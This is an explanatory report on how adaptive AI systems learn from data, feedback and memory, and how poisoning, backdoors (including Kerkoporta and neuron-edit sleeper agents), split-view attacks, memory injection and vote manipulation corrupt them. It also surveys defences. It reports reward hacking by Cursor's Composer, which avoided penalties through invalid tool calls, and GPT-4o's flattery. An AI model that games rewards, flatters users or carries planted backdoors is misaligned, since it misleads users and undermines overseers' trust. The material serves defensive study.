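# Protecting the training data and feedback of AI systems that keep learning

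## How AI systems learn after release and how that learning can be corrupted

An adaptive AI system is one whose weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), stored memory or rules change after release in response to new data or feedback. Spam filters have long worked this way, and the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants increasingly do too. Developers let these systems adapt because a model that stays the same becomes less accurate as prices, product names and customers' questions change, a problem engineers call drift. Users' reactions also provide information that no laboratory test supplies.

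The drawback of learning after release is that the system learns from people its developer does not employ and often cannot identify. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of what a system learns from, so that it behaves as the attacker wants. The first known attack dates from 2006, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), and targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

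### One turn of the cycle

A customer of a home broadband company might ask its AI assistant whether it costs anything to cancel early, and the assistant might reply that there is a £60 fee. The customer may then click a thumbs-down, accept the answer and leave, or write back the next day in a worse mood. A human agent may also rewrite the reply. All of these are feedback channels, routes by which reactions to a system's outputs become material it learns from.

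Over the following week, the company's software collects the conversations, removes names and account numbers, and converts the reactions into training data. The agent's rewritten reply becomes an example of a good answer. The assistant's reply earns a point of reward if the ticket closed and stayed closed. The company also shows some pairs of replies to paid reviewers and records which one they preferred. Engineers then train the checkpoint now in service (a saved version of the model at one point in its training) further on the new data and save the result as a new checkpoint. The new checkpoint must pass a release gate, here perhaps a test of two thousand old questions with known answers, before customers can use it. If it passes, it goes live, and the next week's conversations are with the new checkpoint. If many complaints follow, the company can restore the earlier checkpoint, which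 is called a rollback.

Some commercial products already learn from this kind of material. Intercom sells a customer-service agent, Fin, that resolves 2 million queries a week. VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* reported that the company trained the model on years of its own service data, with rewards that depended on whether customers' problems were resolved. According to Fin, the training data are de-identified records of past conversations and exclude some customers, including those with workspaces hosted in the EU or Australia. In March 2026, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that individual users' sessions with Copilot, its coding assistant, would become training data from 24 April unless they opted out. Accounts belonging to organisations were exempt. The data include users' feedback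 as well as their prompts and code, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*.

The cycle can also run much faster than once a week. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop at the coding-tool company Cursor that can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours. Each round collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' sessions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs tests to catch anything that got worse, and deploys the result. In comparisons on live traffic, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

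### New data, feedback and memory

The broadband company has three ways to change its assistant. It can retrain the weights on new data, such as this month's price list and the agents' rewritten replies. It can train the weights on feedback about the assistant's own answers, so that the assistant does more of what gets good reactions. Or it can write memories or rules to a store that the assistant reads before it answers, which leaves the weights unchanged.

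Developers often retrain models on new data using supervised fine-tuning. The training program shows the model a question and a good answer, then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce that answer. Because the model learns to imitate the example answers, it tends to pick up any mistakes in them.

Preference data record which of two or more outputs a person or a model judged better. In one common design for preference training, engineers first train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then use its scores to train the assistant. In another, they train the assistant directly on the preference data, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

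In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward signal scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model, an automatic test or an outcome such as a closed ticket. Nobody writes out the right answer, so training favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour the designers never wanted.

Large language models usually go through several of these in turn. In NIST's example, developers first pretrain a model on a huge quantity of low-quality internet text, then fine-tune it on a small set of high-quality answers. They then build a reward model from human comparisons and use reinforcement learning to train the language model against it. Updates after release typically repeat the later stages.

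Assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT also learn through memory. According to Microsoft, they keep users' preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions from one conversation to the next. The broadband assistant might store a note that a certain customer has a fee waiver, or a rule that the old plan carries no fee. Companies also connect assistants to document collections, and software adds relevant passages from them to the user's question. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software-security non-profit, treats such a collection as equivalent to training data because it also controls what the model does, and recommends the same protection. A memory entry can take effect in the next conversation without creating a new checkpoint for a release gate to test, but a person can read and delete it, which nobody can do with a single fact in a model's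 weights.

### General damage, targeted changes and backdoors

How easily a defender notices an attack depends on what the attacker wants. Some attackers try to make the system worse at everything until people stop using it, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In early attacks on spam filters, attackers sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and wrongly flagged a larger share of legitimate messages. Damage this widespread usually shows up in ordinary performance figures.

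A targeted change affects only a few chosen cases. The broadband assistant might send anyone who asks about a particular router to one reseller but answer everything else correctly, so its overall accuracy barely changes. NIST describes such attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the resulting classifier mislabelled any image with the patch. Backdoors are hard to find because testers mostly use normal cases, as OWASP points out, and a model has no readable code to search for the trigger. The most serious kind, a secret loyalty, is a threat model with no known cases. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026)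 describes an attacker who uses poisoned data to make an advanced AI system covertly serve the attacker's bid for power.

Later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic pretrained three models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the text, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026). They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data for the fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The largest model still produced the attacker's command in 92.7% of the tests that contained the trigger, and never did so on ordinary requests. The researchers drew 32 samples for each test and counted a success if any one contained the command. A rate of about 8% per sample would be enough to give that figure, though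 8% is still high for an agent that runs thousands of times a day.

Bad data and feedback can also arise without an attacker. A reply that wrongly waives the cancellation fee may get more approval than one that correctly charges it, because customers like good news. Cursor's engineers found two such faults in the rewards they used to train Composer. Their software at first discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls never brought a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The engineers had to change the reward to stop its editing rate from collapsing. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew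 because it flattered users, is another example.

OWASP treats planted falsehoods as a security problem and accidental ones as a data quality problem. The distinction is less clear for a defender, because both enter by the same routes and a single check may catch either. But a check that catches accidental errors, such as those from a biased sample of customers, may still miss planted ones, because an attacker can study the check and work around it.

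### When outputs become the next round's data

Poisoned data can do more damage to a model that is retrained repeatedly than to one trained once, because the corrupted model writes part of the next training set. Suppose a few planted conversations teach the broadband assistant to waive the fee. The new checkpoint then waives it for real customers, who respond with positive feedback, and the logs fill up with approved examples of the wrong answer. These examples have excellent provenance (the record of where data came from and who has changed it), since they come from the company's own system and genuine customers. Deleting the planted conversations at that point would leave most of the problem in place.

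How often the assistant repeats a wrong answer depends heavily on how customers react to it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the assistant gives the wrong answer in 1% of conversations about the fee, and each round of training multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5 because customers reward it. After ten rounds, it gives the wrong answer about 37% of the time. Ten rounds take ten weeks on a weekly schedule and about two days on a five-hour schedule. If customers dislike the answer and each round cuts its odds by a third, the rate falls to about 0.02% after ten rounds.

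Repetition can therefore clean a system as well as corrupt it. Jackson and colleagues emphasize the cleaning, arguing that people trying to get work done apply a stricter test than a benchmark does, and that each attempt by the model to cheat its reward in effect becomes a bug report. This is persuasive for faults that users notice and dislike, but it offers little reassurance about wrong answers that please them or backdoors that almost none of them will ever trigger. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, likewise treats data and models as a closed loop in which a compromise of one can spread to the other. Neither work measures planted corruption growing from round to round in a live product, and the idea that it would grow rests mainly on reasoning about the mechanism.

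### Who can write to each route

Anyone with a website can add to the text that crawlers collect. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, had 37 English-language articles in the public web archive Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release, but DFRLab also cites research in which 250 documents were enough to compromise a model. Text in the archive does not necessarily end up in a model. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce any of them. The same model completed an article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. DFRLab could not run this test on the Pravda pages, most of which are newer than the model.

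Web authors can also influence what a system reads when it answers, which people often confuse with poisoned training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* recounts how a writer published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots repeated it in less than a day. Although the title refers to training data, a day is almost certainly too short for retraining, so the chatbots more likely found the page through search.

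Suppliers of datasets have more direct access because they can alter data before the developer receives it. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses. NIST warns that an attacker can buy a listed domain after its owner lets it expire and put new content there. The supplier may not know this has happened. Annotators, who write example answers or choose between outputs, contribute far less material, but developers use it in the stages that shape behaviour most directly. Developers often recruit annotators in large numbers, and NIST says attackers can poison both their example answers and their preference judgements.

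Users add data to the feedback channels by using the product. One person with many fake accounts can pose as many users, and OWASP gives the example of false reviews that push a product up a recommendation list. Users can also deliver an attack without knowing it. Over 60 days of examining links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant lasting recommendations in the memories of AI assistants. The companies hid instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page, and readers who clicked one sent the instructions to their own assistant. These were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and they were using the technique for marketing. Its effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

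Operators of industrial plants often retrain their intrusion detectors on sensor readings from normal operation to keep up with drift. NIST describes how an attacker who imitates a faulty sensor while those readings are being collected can train the detector to ignore a later attack. Insiders can reach almost everything, including the stored data, the code that turns reactions into rewards, the memory store and the checkpoints.

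### Poison Fountain

In early January 2026 an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, an open attempt to poison AI systems. The project asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data in their pages, where crawlers collecting training text will pick them up. The data consist of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's website declares, "We want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, attributes this aim to a belief that such systems threaten the human species. The claim that the group's members work for major US AI companies rests on the word of a source who spoke to the news site The Register. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* notes that research on how little bad data an attack needs inspired the project.

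One developer has built on the project with *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in that adds the hidden links to every page of an online forum. By default, it also tells crawlers to avoid the poisoned pages, so only those that ignore such requests should collect the material. Sympathy for the tactic extends beyond this project. A Reddit group about data poisoning, created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) likens data poisoning to the bus boycotts and machine-breaking of earlier protest movements.

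Nobody has published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect. It is unknown how many sites serve the links, how much of the material crawlers have collected, how much of that survives developers' filters, and whether any model writes worse code as a result. The Reddit group's best-known success, a false claim about Donald Trump's death that appeared in an AI search summary, shows only that the summary drew on a bad source. Poison Fountain is good evidence that some people want to damage AI models, but weak evidence that they pose much danger. It also tries to cause general damage through web text, and ordinary tests are most likely to reveal attacks of that kind.

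### Where to put the defence

Developers and researchers disagree about which stage of the learning cycle should get the most protection. Some would check data before training, using provenance records and filters to remove suspect examples, so that poisoned data never affects the weights. Others would limit how much any one contributor's feedback can change the system, because they assume some bad feedback will always get in. Supporters of retraining audits would examine every updated model before release, along with the data and rewards that produced it, because a fault may show only in the finished model. Others would rather update often, monitor live use closely and correct faults quickly, because a slow process leaves known errors in place.

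Checking data is a far stronger defence if a filter can recognise poisoned examples in a large dataset without discarding much good data. The case for limiting feedback depends on how much a few accounts or memory entries can shift a system. Audits are worthwhile only if they catch what earlier checks missed, and backdoors are designed to pass ordinary tests. Adding a two-day review to a five-hour update cycle may stop a bad update, but it also leaves existing faults in service for two more days.

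## The case for checking data before training

Before a training run, an engineer can read a poisoned example, see who supplied it and delete it. After the run, its effect on the weights is mixed with the effects of every other example, and nobody can look up which example caused which change. The broadband company can remove 200 planted conversations with one database query if it finds them before it trains. If it finds them three weeks later, it has to work out which checkpoints were trained on them, withdraw those, retrain from the last clean one and search three weeks of logs that contain the corrupted assistant's replies.

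The main official statement of this view is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cyber-defence agency CISA and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is more a list of practices than an argument, but two of its recommendations apply directly to adaptive systems. The first is that developers clean their data before every process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, which would mean nearly five rounds of cleaning a day on Composer's five-hour cycle. The second is that user feedback meet the same security standards as the original training data.

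There is good evidence that corruption can be hard to remove after training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported the experiment described earlier, in which a backdoor survived later training on clean data. OWASP lists ways to clean a finished model. In one, called selective amnesia, engineers retrain the model on clean data with random labels until it forgets both its job and the backdoor, then teach it the job again. This can take as little as 0.1% of the original training data, and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it ran about 30 times faster than training from scratch. But a digit classifier has very little to relearn, while a large language model that forgot its job would lose most of what its developer paid to train.

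### Approved sources and write access

Developers first have to decide where data may come from. The NSA recommends authoritative sources where possible, and says buyers should strongly consider requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data. This gives limited assurance, because a supplier can honestly certify that it knows of no compromised data without ever having checked. OWASP suggests that buyers also review a supplier's testing practices and access controls, and write their expectations about provenance into the contract. The broadband company might approve as sources the billing department's price list, the replies its own agents rewrite and the logs of paying customers.

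The next control limits who can change the data once it arrives. OWASP recommends separate storage areas for outside material, data engineers' work, the training program and data collected in live use. Each area has its own permissions, so a developer can be allowed to read the training data without being able to edit it. OWASP also recommends that different people write, review and deploy feedback datasets and reward functions, so that one dishonest employee cannot do all three. *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends logging who made each change, what they changed and when.

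These measures work well against intruders and insiders but much less well against planted conversations, because when a product learns from its customers, every customer can add to its training data.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint of a file. Suppose the billing department produces a new price list. A program runs a fixed, public procedure on it, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing the cancellation fee from £60 to £6 gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first. A month later, the training program can hash the file again and compare the result with the stored hash. If they differ, either the file or the stored hash has changed.

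An intruder who can rewrite the price list may also be able to rewrite the hash stored beside it. Digital signatures deal with this problem, and they work as follows:

1. The billing department creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who needs to check its files.
2. Its software hashes the price list and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash.
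3. The training program receives the file and the signature, and hashes the file itself.
4. It then runs a checking procedure on its own hash, the signature and the public key. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for that hash.

The intruder can still change the file but cannot produce a valid signature for the new version without the private key. The training program also needs confirmation that the public key belongs to the billing department, which organisations called certificate authorities provide. The NSA recommends signing the original version of each dataset and having anyone who revises it sign the new version. It also recommends signature standards that a future quantum computer could not break.

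A valid signature proves that a file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it, but the file could already have been wrong by then. If a clerk typed the wrong fee, or a bribed annotator marked bad answers as good, the signature will still be valid. It will also be valid if an attacker stole the key and signed the file with it.

### Web pages that change after someone lists them

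Hashes can help protect web datasets, but only to a point. Image collections such as LAION-2B and COYO-700M are largely lists of web addresses. A developer may download an image a year or more after the curator, who compiles the list, added its address. In that time, an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the image with one the curator never saw. The NSA calls this split-view poisoning. Citing research from 2023, it estimates that buying enough domains for an effective attack would cost roughly $1,000 for many datasets, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M.

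The curator can guard against this by publishing a hash of each image along with its address. The developer then hashes each image after downloading it and discards any that don't match, so the attacker's $60 is wasted. Some good data is lost too, because an image that its owner has only resized or compressed will also fail the check. The NSA therefore suggests that curators revisit the pages periodically, check anything that has changed, and remove it or flag it for review.

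Wikipedia poses a different problem, because an attacker can corrupt the text before anyone computes a hash. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month, at known times. If an attacker edits a page shortly before the snapshot, the published copy will contain the false text even if a volunteer corrects the live page an hour later. A hash of that snapshot won't reveal the false text, because it detects only later changes. According to the analysis the NSA cites, attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The recommended defences are to copy pages in random order or to freeze edits until reviewers have seen them, so that an attacker has to keep false text on the page for longer. Both rely on reviewers noticing the bad edit, and the NSA accepts that subtle ones may look valid to people.

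Text from web crawlers is even harder to protect, because it has no curator and no trusted original to hash. The NSA suggests relying on agreement between sites, for instance by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many of them. That would stop someone with one website, but would be less effective against an operator like the Pravda network, which can publish the same claim in many places. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check crawled data properly not to use it until a better system of trust exists. Developers of large language models, who depend on crawled text, are unlikely to take that advice.

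The broadband company's conversation logs are more like crawled pages than like LAION's images, because no earlier, trusted version of a customer's message exists. The company can hash each conversation as it arrives to detect later tampering, but it can't use the hash to tell whether the customer was genuine.

### Histories, versions and quarantine

Once data is in the database, the NSA recommends recording every change to it in an append-only ledger, which people can add to but not rewrite. In one common design, each entry contains the hash of the previous one. If someone alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry. To hide the alteration, they would have to rewrite every later entry, and anyone who had kept a copy of the latest hash could still detect the change. Under the agencies' scheme, even a cropped image goes in as a new entry with a note of what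 changed. The training program checks the database's certificate before each run, and if the check fails, engineers abort the run and audit the whole database.

A company can't easily keep a complete, permanent history if customers can ask it to erase their conversations. The NSA acknowledges that developers may need to delete older material. A company could delete a conversation and keep only its hash and a record of the deletion, which would preserve the chain.

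A versioned dataset is a fixed record of what went into one training run. The company gives each version a number and stores that number with the checkpoint it produced. If the company discovers in June that a reseller was running 40 fake accounts in March, it can find every conversation from those accounts, every dataset version that included one, and every checkpoint trained on those versions. This shows which checkpoints the conversations could have affected, though not what they did to the weights. AWS recommends keeping versions of both data and models so that developers can recover quickly. If the company restores only the old checkpoint, the next training run could include the same conversations again.

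Quarantine means holding new material in a store that the training program cannot read. OWASP's separate area for outside data can serve as this store, and OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommends strict sandboxing to limit a model's exposure to unverified sources. The delay itself is useful, for the same reason that freezing Wikipedia edits is. In a week, the fraud team may close some of the accounts, an agent may correct a bad reply, or a customer who gave a thumbs-up may come back to complain about the bill. The delay also lets the company examine a week's conversations together, and some attacks are visible only across many conversations.

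### Format, distribution and duplicates

The easiest checks test whether each record makes sense. A fee should be a number in a plausible range, a date should not be in the future, and a rating should belong to a conversation that took place. OWASP recommends these checks but does not consider them sufficient against deliberate tampering.

Distribution checks compare a whole batch with earlier ones. The company might track the share of conversations that mention cancellation, the average length of a reply and the proportion that end in a thumbs-up. AWS treats an unexpected shift in such figures as a possible early sign of tampering. The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This rule is not very reliable for a system that learns from customers. A price rise or a network failure can change what people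 ask about overnight, and a patient attacker can avoid causing a sudden shift by adding a few conversations a week. The company therefore has good reason to inspect the data after gradual changes as well as sudden ones.

Developers then remove duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash. For near-copies, a program can break each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and measure how many runs two texts share:

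similarity = runs found in both texts ÷ runs found in either text

If two conversations contain 100 different runs between them and share 80, their similarity is 0.8, and the company might keep only one. The NSA recommends removing duplicates mainly because repeated records make a model less accurate on new cases. Removing duplicates also weakens any attack that relies on repetition, since 300 copies of one false reply are reduced to one. An attacker can evade this by rewording each copy, which is easy with a language model. Duplicate removal also conflicts with the agencies' advice on crawled data, which is to treat the number of sites carrying a claim as evidence for it, so a developer using both methods has to count the copies before deleting them.

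### How content filters work

Content filters come last because they take the most resources and are the most likely to be wrong. They use an example's content to assess whether it is poisoned. OWASP suggests setting two thresholds, so that the filter removes the most abnormal examples automatically and sends moderately abnormal ones to a person. Developers have to find the thresholds by experiment. If they are too strict, the filter throws away rare but valid examples, and the model gets worse at unusual requests. If they are too loose, poisoned examples that resemble normal data get through, and a skilled attacker will try to write such examples.

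**Word-frequency comparison** looks for words or phrases that are much more common in the new data than in data the developer trusts. Suppose a reseller's name appears in 3 of the broadband company's last 50,000 conversations and in 40 of this week's 5,000. Its rate has risen about 133-fold, from 0.006% to 0.8%, and the filter flags all 40 conversations. The method is fast and easy to explain. It would flag the same conversations if the company had just signed a contract with that reseller, so someone has to look into the cause. It can also miss small attacks, because any week's conversations contain many new phrases and five planted examples may not stand out among them.

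**Clustering** works on numerical representations. When a neural network processes an example, it produces a long list of numbers, and examples that the network treats alike get similar lists. The hope is that poisoned examples will form a group of their own, because they share a trigger that the network has learned to use. OWASP lists two versions. In activation clustering, a program sorts examples with the same label into groups according to which parts of the network they activate. A small, tight group within one label is suspicious. The spectral-signature method gives every example a score:

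score = ((r − m) · v)²

Here r is the example's list of numbers, m is the average list across all examples, and v is the direction in which the lists vary most. If the trigger shifts the lists of all the poisoned examples in the same direction, it can create much of that variation, and those examples will get the highest scores. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and trains again.

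In their usual form, both methods need a network already trained on the suspect data, because a network learns to treat the trigger differently from other input only through that training. The developer therefore has to train a disposable model on the data before deciding whether it is safe to train the real one on it. This is manageable for an image classifier or a small fine-tuning set, but very expensive for the pretraining data of a large language model.

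**A language model as judge** reads each example and decides whether it belongs in the dataset. The broadband company could give the judge its current price list and have it flag any reply that contradicts the list. Unlike the statistical methods, a judge can catch a single false statement written in ordinary words. It can also explain its decision to a human reviewer. It is less useful when nothing is wrong with any individual example. If a planted set of conversations recommends one reseller slightly too often, each recommendation may be reasonable, and the judge would have to see hundreds together to notice the pattern. The attacker's text may also include instructions meant to influence the judge's verdict.

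**Training with and without a batch** directly measures the harm a batch of new data does. Researchers at Berkeley proposed this method in 2008 to protect a spam filter, and OWASP lists it as Reject on Negative Impact. The developer trains one small model on trusted data and another on that data plus the new batch, then tests both on messages with known answers. If the first gets 46 out of 50 right and the second gets only 39, the batch is probably harmful and the developer rejects it. The method suited the attacks of that period, which made filters block so much legitimate mail that any sample of that mail would show the damage. But it detects only harm that the test measures. A backdoor would leave both scores at 46 unless one of the test messages contained the trigger.

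The method is also harder to use on large language models, which take too much computation to retrain for every conversation. A 2008 spam filter could retrain in moments, so its operators could test messages one at a time. Developers of large language models have to test large batches or use much smaller models as stand-ins, and poison that has no effect on the small model may still affect the large one.

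### Supplied models

An adaptive system often starts from a model that someone else trained, and every later checkpoint may inherit that model's faults. Even careful checks of each week's conversations won't remove a backdoor that was already in the original model. The NSA says developers of such models should give assurances about their data and sources, and it urges caution with any model that lacks those assurances.

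Later official guidance also treats data and models as parts of one supply chain. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), covers both, along with software, hardware and outside services. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists the NSA and the British, Canadian, Japanese, Singaporean and South Korean agencies among the partners in this March 2026 revision. OWASP updated its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that data and model poisoning ranks fifth, directly after supply chain risks.

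In November 2026 Microsoft published several pieces of research on how attackers could exploit this dependence. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of the same researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed technical study in which the team acted as an attacker who fine-tunes a freely available model, plants a backdoor and offers the result for others to download. The team used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command, such as one that deleted the user's work, when it came across the trigger while working on the user's files.

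The strongest versions of the backdoor worked in 84% to 95% of trials on software projects the models had not seen in training. The models almost never issued the command when the trigger was absent, so ordinary use would be unlikely to expose the backdoor. Further reinforcement learning on legitimate coding tasks did not weaken it. In the smaller model, the backdoor's success rate was 94.8% before that training and 96.2% after.

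Performance tests would not reliably deter a buyer. After its extra training, the smaller model scored 35.6% on a benchmark of command-line tasks, compared with 31.0% for the clean original, so a developer comparing the two might well choose the poisoned one. On a second benchmark, of real software repairs, it scored 40.9%, compared with 42.9% for the original. The larger model did not recover as well, finishing about 4 points below the clean version on the command-line tasks and 7 points below on the repairs, although much of the gap came from runs that hit the time limit. A buyer who had the clean model's scores might notice the drop, but few would conclude from it that the model was dangerous.

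Where to put the checks depends partly on how much poisoned data an attack needs. Syros and colleagues started with about 2,400 clean examples of coding work. When they added poisoned examples equal to 10% of that number or less, the backdoor never worked on unfamiliar projects. It began to work at 25%, or about 600 examples, and became reliable at 50%, or about 1,200. An outsider would find it very hard to slip 1,200 bad records into another company's set of 2,400 unnoticed, but someone who publishes a finished checkpoint controls all the training data and doesn't have to hide the poisoned examples from anyone.

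The results also suggest that a content filter could have caught these examples. The backdoor worked reliably only when the reasoning in the poisoned examples openly mentioned the trigger, which a language model checking the data should notice. Without such reasoning, the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. Future attacks may not have this weakness, since Syros and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained backdoored models whose reasoning looked innocent. Not every kind of attack needs such a large share of poisoned data, either. Hu and colleagues poisoned a far smaller share of their pretraining text, although that was still about 100 million of 100 billion tokens.

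An attacker can also corrupt a model without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. Even a perfect inspection of the training data would miss such an edit. Microsoft also found that the most capable AI agents can detect these edits by looking for anomalies in the weights.

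Hashes and signatures help with supplied models as they do with data. If an honest developer signs a model and someone later edits ten neurons, the signature check fails. OWASP says the check must cover every file needed to run the model, including the configuration and vocabulary files, because changing any of them can alter the model's behaviour. It also recommends taking a fingerprint of the approved weights after training and comparing it before each deployment. If the publisher planted a backdoor, as in the Kerkoporta experiments, the signature will still be valid and will show only who published the model.

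A backdoor scanner is the nearest equivalent to a content filter for a finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that relies on models' tendency to memorise training data. The scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of that data, which in a backdoored model often include the poisoned examples and the trigger. It then tests suspicious phrases for signs that they take over the model's attention or make its output unusually predictable. Microsoft tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false positive rate. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same response. It also needs the model's files, so a company that rents a model through an online service cannot use it and has to rely on the provider's assurances.

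## The case for limiting the influence of feedback

A broadband company's data filter can catch a reply that quotes the wrong cancellation fee, because the reply contradicts the price list. A thumbs-up gives the filter much less to check, because a satisfied customer and someone paid by a reseller send the same click. Some dishonest feedback will therefore pass any inspection. Supporters of influence limits would build the system so that no person or small group can change it much, even with feedback that looks genuine.

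Limits also hold up better than filters when an attacker tries harder. An attacker can offset a filter that removes 99% of false votes by sending 100 times as many. If the company counts only one vote per customer on each topic, repeat votes have no effect, and the attacker has to control more customers.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) advises developers to assume that attackers will abuse any feedback mechanism, and to make sure that a small group of users or internet addresses can't supply a large share of the training data. Spammers had tried to retrain Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail, and Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan also left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking. Spam filters are far simpler than language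 models, but researchers have since changed language models through users' votes too.

Training on preferences is in effect an election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) cites research showing that common training methods amount to a voting rule, most notably the Borda count, in which an option earns a point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. A developer who pools all the votes and trains on them has adopted such a rule, often without deciding who may vote or how many times.

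### Who is voting

The company can start by checking that its voters are real, separate people. It might ignore feedback from accounts less than 90 days old, so that an attacker has to plan months ahead or buy older accounts. It might also look for accounts that share a payment card or device, or that often vote within the same few minutes. Members of one household often share these things, so counting linked accounts as one voter makes more sense than closing them. The company can then limit how many votes each account casts in a week.

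These measures raise the price of an attack. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) worked out the price for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer:

cost = (accounts × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + preparation

The number of accounts an attacker needs is the number of actions divided by the limit per account, rounded up. With no defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the attacker pays only for preparation. Here that meant training a program to recognise which model had written an answer, which the researchers estimated would cost $440. A compulsory login raises the price of each account, a rate limit raises the number of accounts needed, and a puzzle that is difficult for bots raises the price of each action.

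Suppose an attacker wants to cast 1,000 votes on the broadband assistant's replies in one week, and the company allows each account five votes a week. The attacker needs 200 accounts, which cost £400 at £2 each. If only paying customers can vote and the cheapest contract is £25 a month, the accounts cost £5,000. Lowering the limit to one vote a week raises that to £25,000. But a low limit also restricts the customers who give the most feedback. The Chatbot Arena researchers suggest the median user's activity as one possible limit, which would restrict nearly half of genuine users.

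A rich attacker can still pay for more influence. Bursztein blames the busy black market in accounts and internet addresses on the widespread use of rate limits, and the Chatbot Arena team accepts that someone could hire many real people to vote.

The team also tested whether voting patterns reveal attackers. Its program estimates how likely a genuine user would be to cast an account's series of votes, and flags the account if fewer than 1% of simulated genuine users have voting patterns as unusual. This caught attackers who promoted one model and otherwise voted at random, but not those who copied the public rankings in their other votes. The team then considered publishing slightly false rankings, which would expose anyone who copied them, but the more noise it added, the less useful the rankings became to everyone else.

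A threshold of 1% also produces many false alarms. If 40,000 genuine customers vote, the test will flag about 400 of them, compared with at most 200 of the attacker's accounts. The company would do better to reduce the weight of flagged votes than to ban the people who cast them.

### What a vote means

Paid reviewers are easier to check than customers, because the company can mix questions with known answers into their work. A reviewer who guesses between two replies has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such calibration tasks, along with periodic audits, as remedies for reviewers whose standards change over time. The tasks catch careless reviewers much better than corrupt ones, because a reviewer who has taken a reseller's money can answer every test question honestly and lie only about the reseller's router.

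The company can look at how its customers voted on replies that can be checked against the price list, even though it can't give the customers a test. If most customers gave a thumbs-up to replies that wrongly waived the fee, the company shouldn't use customer votes to teach the assistant about fees.

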